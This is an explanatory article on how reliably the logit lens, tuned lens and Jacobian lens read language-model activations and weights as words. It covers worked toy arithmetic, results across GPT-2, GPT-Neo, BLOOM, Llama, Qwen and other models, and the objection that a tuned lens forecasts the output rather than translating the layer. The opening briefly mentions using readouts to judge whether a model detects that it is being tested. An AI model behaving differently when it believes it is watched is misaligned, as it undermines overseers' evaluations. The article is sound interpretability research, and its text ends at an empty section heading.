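# How reliably can a language model's activations and weights be read as words?

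## Reading an internal vector as a list of words

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Between input and prediction, it works entirely with vectors, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. It turns a vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary only at the final step. Since 2020, researchers have applied that same step to vectors from earlier in the computation and to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. This produces a ranked list of tokens that is often readable. People have used such lists to argue about where a model retrieves a fact, which language it works in internally, and whether it detects that someone is testing it. Some of these arguments hold up much better than others, and understanding why requires knowing what the final step does.

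### From text to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of layers on top of one another. The model first swaps each token for a vector by looking it up in a table. Each layer then does two things. Its attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and its feed-forward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. The vector that accumulates these updates at one token position is the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer is a hidden state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write one layer's work as

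h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and F_ℓ is everything the layer adds. Applying this repeatedly gives a fact that most of the methods below lean on, and which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, spell out: the hidden state at any layer equals the original token vector plus the sum of all the updates so far.

Three operations turn the last hidden state into a prediction. Final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a gain learned in training. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the vector is that token's logit, or raw score. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive next-token probabilities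 that add up to one.

A made-up model with two-number vectors and a vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the arithmetic, leaving normalisation out. Let the rows of W_U be (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (1, 1) for "the", and let the hidden state be (1.2, 0.4). The logits are

- Paris: 2 × 1.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 2.4
- Rome: 0 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8
- the: 1 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6

and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.61, 0.12 and 0.27.

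"The" comes second even though nothing in the state is specifically about it. Its row lies halfway between the other two, so anything that favours "Paris" also favours "the". Overlap of this kind is unavoidable in real vocabularies. The largest GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens but vectors of only 1,600 numbers, so the rows can't all point in unrelated directions.

Normalisation can affect both the probabilities and the order of the tokens. Doubling the toy state to (2.4, 0.8) keeps the order but raises the probability of Paris from 0.61 to 0.80, and rescaling the vector to a standard size removes this effect of length. The learned gains can also change the order. Gains of 0.5 and 2 on the two coordinates would turn (1.2, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8) and put Rome on top. Some published formulas omit normalisation for simplicity, so two people who both report a projection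 through W_U may have computed slightly different things.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried the final step on GPT-2's earlier hidden states and called the method the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The calculation works for h from any layer, because every layer of the model outputs a vector of the same length and W_U accepts any vector of that length. A vector of random numbers would also produce a list of words, so getting a list, even one with a clear top token, is not yet evidence of anything.

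When the vector is a real hidden state h, the list shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. Belrose and colleagues explain that the model's true output comes from h plus all the updates that later layers add, and that the logit lens sets those updates to zero. Suppose that in the toy model the remaining layers add (−0.8, 0.8). The final state is then (0.4, 1.2), and the model predicts Rome with probability 0.61, although the lens put Paris first at the earlier layer. If the later updates are far from zero on average, the final step may also depend on their presence, and an early hidden state is then a kind of input that the final step never received in training.

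*interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. Later layers can undo the rotation, so no information is lost, but applying W_U between layers would return nonsense. In the toy case, a quarter turn takes (1.2, 0.4) to (−0.4, 1.2), and the logits become −0.8 for Paris, 2.4 for Rome and 0.8 for "the", which ranks Paris last.

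nostalgebraist offers two reasons why real models don't do this. First, each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the vector stays in the same coordinates by default. Second, developers usually train transformers with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. One change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 altogether, so training favours many small steps in a shared set of coordinates over a few large ones. These are tendencies, not guarantees. In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name shared coordinates as the main assumption behind the whole family of methods, and expect it to hold better for the residual stream than for vectors inside a block. Representational drift is a change from layer to layer in the directions that encode the same information. Later versions of the lens use learned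 translations to correct for it.

Not every current model has a single residual stream, either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model, carries four in parallel, with learned weights that set how much of each stream enters a block and how the block's output is distributed among them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured how closely the four align. They start out identical, but from layer 1 onwards the average cosine similarity between them is about 0.40, where 1 would mean the same direction. Projecting one stream therefore gives only a partial view of what the model holds at that position. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) criticizes most interpretability methods for assuming a single stream. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) works around the problem by applying the logit lens to each stream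 separately and then disabling streams one at a time, since two streams that look alike can have different functions.

### Projecting activations and projecting weights

Nothing restricts the trick to whole hidden states. Vocabulary projection is the general name for multiplying any internal vector by W_U, and the ranked list that comes back is a readout. Because a hidden state is a sum, and dot products respect sums, one can project each part separately and the logits will add up. Here is the toy state (1.2, 0.4) split into three parts:

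| Part | Vector | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token vector | (0.5, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attention update | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Feed-forward update | (0.6, −0.2) | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | (1.2, 0.4) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Someone who projected only the attention update would read "Rome" from a state whose overall readout is "Paris". Both readings are right about their own vector. (In a real model the additivity holds only once the normalisation's scale is fixed for the prompt in question, and it never holds for the probabilities, because softmax isn't linear.)

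Everything in that table is an activation, a vector that the model computes from a particular prompt. Weights stay the same across prompts. For instance, a neuron in a feed-forward block has a fixed output vector. When the neuron fires, it adds that vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the strength of the firing. If the vector is (0.3, −0.1), its projection is 0.6 for Paris, −0.2 for Rome and 0.2 for "the", and we can compute this without running the model. The projection is the same whether the neuron fires with strength 2 and supplies the whole feed-forward update in the table, or stays at zero and contributes nothing.

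A readout of an activation applies to one point in one text. A readout of a weight shows what a component would promote if it were activated, but not when that happens, how strongly, or with which sign. In some designs a neuron's activation can be negative, which reverses its effect. Zhang and colleagues list attention-head outputs among the activations that researchers project, and neuron output vectors and sparse autoencoder directions among the weights. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. All of these readouts depend on the assumption about shared coordinates.

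### Four tests of a readout

A paper's claim that a readout "works" may mean any of several things. The later cases repeatedly use four distinct tests, so each test needs a name.

- The output test: the readout matches what the model eventually predicts.
- The concept test: the readout contains an intermediate concept that the experimenter had fixed in advance.
- The intervention test: changing the direction that the readout names changes the model's behaviour in the way the name predicts.
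- The stability test: the readout survives changes that should make no difference, such as a new random seed or a different sample of text for fitting the lens.

The output test is the easiest to run because it works on any text and needs no labels. It can count how often the readout's top token matches the model's, or compute the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. But a readout can pass for uninteresting reasons. Near the last layer, the logit lens ignores so few updates that its readout will be close to the model's output anyway. A lens with trained parts can also learn to guess the answer from hints in the hidden state, which helps predict the model's output but is less useful for finding out what the model is doing at that layer.

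An intermediate concept is one that the model has to work out on the way to an answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 mentally while copying out an unrelated sentence. Their Jacobian lens, which first passes the hidden state through an average of its effects on later outputs, showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. Anyone could have named "nine" beforehand, which matters because a person who searches tens of thousands of tokens across dozens of layers and chooses the target afterwards will nearly always find something.

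A readout with "nine" at the top fails the output test at that layer, as it should, because the model is about to produce the next piece of the copied sentence. A readout can also do badly on the concept test because it does well on the output test. Belrose and colleagues train the tuned lens to match the model's final prediction, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps.

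Neither of these shows that the model uses the information the readout names. Probes have had the same problem for years. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recover specific information, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain that information. But as Barez and colleagues point out, the information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. They make the same objection to the logit lens.

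Testing for use means interfering with the model as it runs. Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, h + αv, where v is the direction under test and α sets the strength. Ablation removes a component or a direction to see how the output changes. For a direction v, one subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h − (h·v / v·v) v

A swap removes one concept's direction and adds another's. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and saw "Soccer" in the readout just before the answer. When they replaced the Soccer direction with the one for Rugby, Claude named rugby.

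The prediction has to be specific, because a hard enough shove in any direction will change the output somehow. Belrose and colleagues accordingly ask for two things: directions that matter a lot to the lens should matter a lot to the model, and a change that shifts the lens's readout in a certain way should shift the model's output similarly. Even then there are traps in both directions:

- At the last hidden state, success is mere arithmetic. Adding the row (2, 0) to the toy state raises the logit for Paris by 4, whatever the model was doing.
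- Removing a direction has side effects. Ablating the Paris direction from (1.2, 0.4) leaves (0, 0.4), which takes Paris to zero but also cuts "the" from 1.6 to 0.4.
- If ablation changes nothing, the model may still use the information, since a second copy or another route can preserve the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues warn.

A direction can pass the intervention test and still fail the output test, because it can affect what the model writes later without affecting its immediate output. When Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" while Claude was processing the user's message, the model did not mention lightning until it came to describe an implanted thought.

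A readout can also depend on the text used to fit the lens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept the hidden states of the model Ministral-3-8B fixed and changed only the text used to fit a Jacobian lens. The top token differed on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, between lenses fitted on English and Chinese text, but on only 1% to 10% between lenses fitted on two samples of text in the same language. In one example from the model Qwen3.5-9B, with a prompt about the capital of the UK, one lens gives "London" and the other gives the Chinese word for London. Either readout could show which city the state points to, but the two would lead to opposite conclusions about which language the model was working in.

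Stability alone proves very little, because a method that returned "the" for every hidden state would be perfectly stable. The plain logit lens also passes any stability test that varies the fitting text, since it has nothing to fit. More informative tests for the logit lens check whether a readout stays the same when the prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, or whether it reappears in a second copy of the model trained from a different random seed.

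## Direct projection in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and later models

Much of the logit lens's reputation comes from GPT-2. nostalgebraist applied it to the largest version, with 48 layers, as the model processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, and plotted the top token at every second layer. *interpreting GPT* describes a common progression from nonsense in the very early layers to words of roughly the right type, then to better guesses. Some positions skip a stage. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess is "oreceptor", and later layers settle on "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess is "million", and the last layers settle on a comma. The abstract continues with "billion", so the readout correctly converged on GPT-2's incorrect prediction.

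By the middle layers, the token that GPT-2 would eventually choose usually ranked near the top, even if it wasn't first. One exception was a prompt that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", which it only had to copy from the previous sentence, but the word ranked low until the last few layers.

Before the first layer, the lens returns the input token. After a single layer, the distribution was already closer (in KL divergence) to the model's final output than to the input, though nostalgebraist had expected the input to fade gradually as the prediction took over. Commenters pointed out that KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so nostalgebraist added the reverse measurement and the rank of the input token at each layer. The jump was still there but much smaller. Input tokens often ranked in the hundreds or low thousands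 out of 50,257, well above chance, so the readout still reflects the input, but looking only at the top token would miss this. The ranks also varied with context. Those of three commas in the same passage changed very differently across layers, and the first "plasma" stayed unusually high.

All of this came from a few passages, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) notes that the 2020 post gave no quantitative evidence of gradual refinement. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) gives some for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The prediction improves step by step, but much of the improvement comes in the second half of the layers. The accuracy of the top token rises by about 1 to 2 percentage points per layer at first and by 5 to 6 points per layer at layers 7 to 9.

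### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They included CTRL, a Salesforce model, and GPT-Neo, a family that the research group EleutherAI built as an open counterpart to GPT-3. The plain lens extracted little from GPT-Neo. nostalgebraist therefore tried an altered decoder, which skips the layers in between but keeps the model's last one:

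softmax(W_U norm(h + F_L(h)))

Here F_L(h) is the update that the last layer would make if it received h directly. The change helped dramatically with some models, according to a note that nostalgebraist added to the original post. This improvement would make sense if the last layer helps convert the vector into the form that W_U needs. But the last layer, like the final step, never received such early hidden states in training, so it may not convert them properly.

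The altered decoder only partly fixed direct projection for GPT-Neo. When Belrose and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-2.7B the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the altered decoder produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of 32. On the same text, their tuned lens, which learns a translation for each layer, produced sensible predictions at earlier layers, so those layers contained information that direct projection missed.

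Direct projection failed differently on BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience project, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers, the top token was often the input token itself. This is arguably a more dangerous failure than gibberish, because the words look sensible. If the list at the word "capital" begins with "capital", the reader can't tell from the list that this is a repeat of the input and not a prediction.

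### Rotating the model and rotating one layer

The quarter turn of the toy state put Rome above Paris only because W_U stayed fixed. If W_U turns with the state, the readout doesn't change.

| What turns | State | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1.2, 0.4) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| State and W_U | (−0.4, 1.2) | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| State only | (−0.4, 1.2) | −0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

In the middle case, the rows of W_U become (0, 2) for Paris, (−2, 0) for Rome and (−1, 1) for "the", and every dot product comes out as before. The same holds for any rotation R of the whole model. Every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream has to turn along with the stream, and then

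(W_U Rᵀ)(R h) = W_U h

because Rᵀ undoes R. The individual coordinates of the residual stream therefore have no meaning of their own as far as the lens is concerned. Only their relation to W_U matters.

Final normalisation complicates this slightly. Rescaling to a standard length is harmless, since a rotation doesn't change length, but the learned gains act on individual coordinates. With the earlier gains of 0.5 and 2, the unrotated toy model gives Rome a logit of 1.6 and Paris 1.2. If we rotate the state and W_U but leave the gains where they are, Paris gets 4.8 and Rome 0.4. Multiplying the gains into W_U before rotating anything fixes this, because it leaves every gain at 1. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which can be handled the same way. Whether to include the gains also matters in practice, and nostalgebraist's original plots left them out.

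When only the state turns, Rome gets a probability of about 0.80. A later layer could restore the original state by adding (1.6, −0.8), and the model would then output Paris. If that layer is the last one, the altered decoder also gets the right answer. If several layers together turn the state back, keeping only the last is not enough, which is one possible explanation for the partial success on GPT-Neo.

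Real models seem to undergo a milder change than a clean quarter turn. Belrose and colleagues compared layers of Pythia 12B, another EleutherAI model, by their covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates of the hidden state vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices were, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. This is the main evidence for representational drift, but it is somewhat indirect, because a covariance matrix can also change when later layers add new information in the same coordinates.

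Neighbouring layers apparently remain close. When Belrose and colleagues removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only the first layer's removal did serious damage. This suggests that the first layer makes a large change and the later layers make small ones that add up, which fits nostalgebraist's observation about the input.

### Three suspected causes

None of this explains why GPT-2 is readable and GPT-Neo is not. One plausible explanation is tied embeddings. Many developers use the same table to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens, which saves parameters. A model that shares this table between input and output might also represent words the same way in the layers between. GPT-2 does tie its embeddings, as nostalgebraist confirmed from OpenAI's code.

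The standard releases of GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT also use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, as does Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) projected Gemma-2-2B's activations layer by layer on a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. Up to about layer 6, the readouts mostly matched the input. Over the following layers, many positions returned junk, including fragments of programming code such as "AddTagHelper" and "BoxDecoration". From layer 21 of 26, plausible next words predominated. Sharing the embedding matrix evidently doesn't make the middle layers readable.

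Tying does help explain why the lens echoes the input. Suppose the toy model is tied and is given "Paris". The vector that enters the first layer is then the row for Paris, (2, 0), and W_U scores Paris at 4, "the" at 2 and Rome at 0. The lens will return the input until the layers have added enough to outweigh it. BLOOM, OPT and Gemma-2-2B behave roughly like this. In GPT-2, the input is no longer the top token after the first layer.

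Very large activations may also make readouts worse. In many transformers a few coordinates of the hidden state vary far more than the rest, and Belrose and colleagues warn that a lens may do badly simply because it depends on them. In Pythia 12B, two such coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from then on, but the covariance still drifts when those two are left out. GPT-2, the model on which the lens became known, has very large activations as well, as the LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* points out. Their presence alone therefore can't distinguish the readable models from the others.

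The remaining explanation, drift, fits the facts best, but it is closer to a description of the problem than a cause. It doesn't explain why GPT-Neo should drift more than GPT-2. According to Hugging Face's documentation, one difference is that GPT-Neo by default alternates ordinary attention with attention limited to a window of 256 tokens. But OPT-125M has no such windows, and its readouts are also poor.

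### DoLa and the missing gradual refinement

If predictions really do develop gradually across layers, it should be possible to exploit the difference between an early readout and the final one. DoLa is a decoding method built on that idea. At each step it takes logit-lens readouts from a set of earlier layers and picks the layer P whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then scores each token x that passes a probability threshold by how much it has gained:

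score(x) = log q_L(x) − log q_P(x)

where q_L is the model's final probability and q_P the probability at layer P. In the toy model, let the early state be (1.2, 0.4) and the final state (0.4, 1.2). Rome scores 1.6, "the" scores 0 and Paris scores −1.6. The hope is that factual knowledge enters in later layers, so that the tokens that gain the most are more likely to be true.

The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first generation of Meta's Llama models. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models, searching for the best settings for each. One measure was the share of probability that a model gives to correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised this share from 0.41 to 0.52 for Llama 1 7B and from 0.37 to 0.52 for Pythia 6.9B. It made no difference for Llama 3 8B, Mistral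 7B or OLMo 7B, and it lowered the share from 0.63 to 0.46 for Qwen 2 72B. On FACTOR, a test of factual text completion, Pythia's accuracy dropped from 51% to 48%.

To find out why, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to track the correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed at low probability for most of the network and then rose sharply at the same layer, so a contrast with an early layer does little to show which answer is correct. The readouts may still have been accurate, with these models' output predictions forming late and abruptly. That is evidence against treating GPT-2's steady refinement as the general pattern.

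The same team looked for a cause but found no pattern linking the results to number of layers or attention heads, vocabulary size, vector size, attention type, activation function or context length. They also suspected the second stage of pretraining that many recent developers use, but OLMo's published intermediate checkpoints show the late jump after 100 billion training tokens, long before any second stage. The oddest result came from Gemma 2 9B, which Google trained to imitate a larger model. Its top token had a probability of nearly 1.0 in early layers. Given how the 2B version behaves, that token may be the input token, in which case the high probability doesn't reflect a prediction of the next token.

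### How late answers appear in recent models

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) made the most extensive recent comparison in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*. They asked 18 models from eight families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, to name figures from ten mythological traditions, such as a tradition's god of war. Using the plain logit lens, they recorded how deep in the network the first token of the correct name became the top prediction in at least 5% of cases. No model reached even this low threshold before 88% of its depth. The median was 96%, roughly the second-to-last layer of a 32-layer model.

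Probes could identify a figure's culture at earlier layers in most of the models, and Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent cultural knowledge well before they decode it. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two methods were tested on different tasks. The probe was used on sentences that already contained the figure's name, for example to recognise that Väinämöinen is Finnish, whereas the lens was used on questions that the model had to answer with the name.

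Their patching experiment, which copied hidden states from a question about one culture into a question about another, is a better check on the lens. In the first third of the network, this hardly ever transferred the answer. The effect peaked at a median of 89% of depth, though part of that peak is automatic, because replacing a state just before the output replaces the output. Since patching doesn't read hidden states through W_U, the early result suggests that the answer is missing from that position in the early layers, not just written in coordinates the lens can't read.

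Prompt format can also spoil a readout. When Qwen3.6-27B was prompted with its chat template, every layer read as "Here", presumably because the reply was about to open with a polite sentence. The names appeared only after Chelombitko and colleagues removed the template.

Arithmetic answers also appear late. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied DeepSeek V3 on problems that required it to work out two hidden values and add them, with only filler dots before the answer. On problems the model got right, the lens recovered the sum 88.5% of the time at layer 59, just before the output layer, and 89.8% of the time at the output layer. The lens ranked the sum only against other whole-number tokens, rather than the full vocabulary.

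Audio models that do similar jobs differ in the layers at which the lens picks up the final token. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often that token was among the lens's top three. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was 40% in the middle layers and rose again from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and then rose steeply.

These are all output tests. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, ran a concept test, which is harder, using questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Spain is the intermediate concept that links the building to the capital. They measured how often this linking entity appeared in the lens's top 100 tokens and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. When Gemma-4-E4B answered alone and correctly, the difference was 0.78 in layers close to the output, so the plain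 logit lens can pick up an intermediate step that doesn't appear in the answer.

The logit lens did much worse after other agents in the conversation had talked the model into a wrong answer, scoring 0.05 for Gemma, 0.06 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 for Qwen3.6-27B. The Jacobian lens still found the original link in some of those cases, but for Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou had chosen the layers partly because the Jacobian lens did better there. The logit lens still ranked the link above the unrelated entity in all three models, though not in the top 100, so whether it found the concept depends a good deal on the rank cutoff.

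Occasionally a model has no useful layer to choose. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) used the logit lens to measure the strength, or "loudness", of two signals. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, both signals peaked at layer 13. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the curve was flat from layer 0 to layer 33, and its nominal peak at layer 2 carried no information about depth.

These figures come from different kinds of tests, so they don't show that GPT-2 settles on a word halfway through and newer models only at the end. nostalgebraist mostly looked at ordinary words in running text, where a rough guess is easy, and counted a high rank as a good sign. The recent studies test specific facts and often require the correct answer to rank first. In GPT-2, "plasma" also appeared only at the end. The same differences affect comparisons in the table below.

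| Family | What the logit lens returned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Final token usually near the top by the middle layers; input rarely on top after layer 1 | *interpreting GPT* |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Nothing readable before layer 21 of 32, even with the last layer kept | Belrose and colleagues |
| BLOOM 560M, OPT-125M | Often the input token, in more than half the layers | Belrose and colleagues |
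| Llama 3 | Correct names only in the last 12% of depth | Chelombitko and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 and 3.6 | Correct names only in the last 12% of depth; chat template can hide them | Chelombitko and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | Input, then many junk tokens, then next words from layer 21 of 26 | Lys and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Unspoken link readable near the output when the model answers alone | Ni and Zou |
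| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Similar shift from input to output, measured by vector similarity and not by decoded words | Lys and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Correct sums at layer 59, just before the output layer | *Reading Between the Dots* |

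## The tuned lens: learning a translation for each layer

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens for layers that hold a prediction in a form W_U can't decode directly, such as the middle layers of GPT-Neo. The lens applies a separate correction to each layer's hidden state, then uses the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix.

They derive it in two steps. The first adds a constant vector b, the offset, which can stand in for the average of the later updates that the logit lens leaves out. The second step allows for representational drift. Hidden states may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer", according to the documentation of the accompanying software library, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, and a matrix A can undo the rotating and stretching. For layer ℓ, this gives

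tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Belrose and colleagues call A and b together a translator. For the largest GPT-2, each A has about 2.6 million entries. A new W_U learned for each layer would have about 80 million. When they tried this kind of probe, it needed much more training and often ended up predicting worse.

To train the translators, they run the model on ordinary text, record its hidden states and final distributions, and adjust A and b to minimise the average of

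KL(final distribution ‖ tuned lens(h))

The model's weights stay frozen during training. The target is whatever the model predicts, including its mistakes, so no correct answers are needed. Each translator starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and b as zero, so an untrained tuned lens is exactly the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each and takes less than an hour for a full set of translators on a machine with eight GPUs.

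The toy model shows what a successful translator does. After the quarter turn, the logit lens ranks Rome first for the state (−0.4, 1.2), although later layers turn the state back and the model predicts Paris. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 2.4 bits (the unit when the logarithms have base 2). One matrix that removes this error is the quarter turn in the opposite direction:

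A = [0 1; −1 0], b = (0, 0)

A(−0.4, 1.2) = (1.2, 0.4)

This restores the original logits, so Paris has the highest logit and the KL divergence is zero. The same A works for every state turned in the same way, so one matrix per layer is enough.

### How it did in 2023

Belrose and colleagues trained tuned lenses on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model. They tested each lens on 16.4 million tokens and measured perplexity, which is e to the power of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison, and its results varied less between separately trained models. On BLOOM 560M, its perplexity was lower both with and without the model's last layer kept in place, so it adds something that nostalgebraist's altered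 decoder doesn't.

They also measured bias, meaning how far a lens's average prediction over a dataset is from the model's own average. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the logit lens's layer-by-layer readouts can't represent a belief that responds to evidence, because a rational agent's beliefs don't drift in a predictable direction.

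The tuned lens has much less bias, but low bias is easy to achieve. A lens that ignored the hidden state and always returned each token's average probability would have no bias, and it might well have a lower perplexity than a logit lens that is off by 4 bits.

Transfer between layers is better evidence that the translators capture something real. Belrose and colleagues applied each translator for Pythia 12B to the other layers and measured how much the loss rose. The increase was usually small for nearby layers and larger for pairs of layers whose covariance matrices were less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and loss increase was −0.78), which makes those matrices more convincing as evidence of drift. Translators from layers with the two very large coordinates did worse on earlier layers without them than translators from those earlier layers did on the later ones.

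The translators also remain usable after the model is fine-tuned. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's own W_U and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna directly. On general text, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. On a set of assistant conversations, they found no significant difference.

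### Causal basis extraction

A lens could predict the output well by using directions in the hidden state that the model itself ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to the lens and then removes them from the model. It works as follows:

1. Choose a direction v of length 1 at some layer, and erase it from the hidden states by replacing each state's component along v with the dataset average h̄:

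   h − (h·v − h̄·v) v

2. Run the lens on the original and the erased states. The average KL divergence between the two readouts is the influence of v on the lens.
3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.
4. Erase each of these directions from the model's hidden states at that layer, let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the model's output moves.

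The ablation formula given earlier replaces a component with its average, which disrupts the model less than setting it to zero. A component that is large but nearly constant carries almost no information about the text, yet later layers may depend on it. Setting it to zero could disrupt those layers and so make the component look informative.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the tuned lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. Belrose and colleagues found no direction that strongly influenced the lens but had little effect on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens overall, and even the least influential directions shifted its output by at least 0.002 bits.

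They then tested whether changing a layer's state shifts the lens's readout and the model's output in the same way. On Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced a state's components along them with those from another, randomly chosen text. The two shifts agreed more at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

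The tuned lens does well on both of these intervention tests, but the tests measure effects on next-token prediction. They show that the lens uses directions the model also uses for its output. They don't show whether the lens's words describe the information in the layer.

### Translation or forecast

The main objection to the tuned lens is that a map trained to match the output may report what the model will say later. The toy numbers show why its training can't rule this out. Imagine two models:

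- In the first, the layer holds Paris in rotated coordinates, and later layers turn the vector back.
- In the second, nothing has been rotated. The layer holds Rome, and later layers work out Paris from it, much as a model might get from a country to its capital.

In both models the hidden state is (−0.4, 1.2), the later layers add (1.6, −0.8), and the final state is (1.2, 0.4). If the later layers treat other states the same way in both models, training will produce the same translators, because it uses only the hidden states and the final distributions. The tuned lens will put Paris first in both cases. This is a correct translation of the first model's hidden state, but in the second model it is a prediction of a step that hasn't happened yet, and the logit lens's reading of the layer, Rome, was correct.

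Belrose and colleagues point out that their training target does not reward the lens for learning information the model hasn't learned, a problem that can arise with probes trained on correct answers. But the target doesn't stop the lens from adding knowledge that the model only brings in at a later layer.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, explains the objection in terms of correlation. If a model is processing something about basketball, a fitted map gives the best guess of what the final layer will contain, including associated concepts that later layers haven't computed yet. The review loosely describes the tuned lens as a regression from one residual stream to another. The lens is actually fitted to the final distribution over tokens, but the argument applies to either target.

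*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one prompt, the answer was "red" and the unspoken intermediate step was "Mars". The tuned lens put "red" first from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, and showed "Mars" and then "red" only in the upper layers. When the model was reading a line of poetry or a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens returned the next token, which was whitespace. For the sequence of a fluorescent protein, it returned the next letter.

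Gurnee and colleagues suggest that early layers contain enough information to identify the kind of token that is coming, and that the lens then returns the most likely token of that kind. The intermediate concepts "Mars", "nine" and "big" did appear at some layers, but further down the list, because the predicted outputs took the top places. This is expected from the softmax and the training target together, since any probability on "Mars" is an error if the model is about to write "red". In their scored comparison, the tuned lens recovered fewer known intermediate concepts than either the logit lens or the Jacobian lens.

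### The offset in early layers

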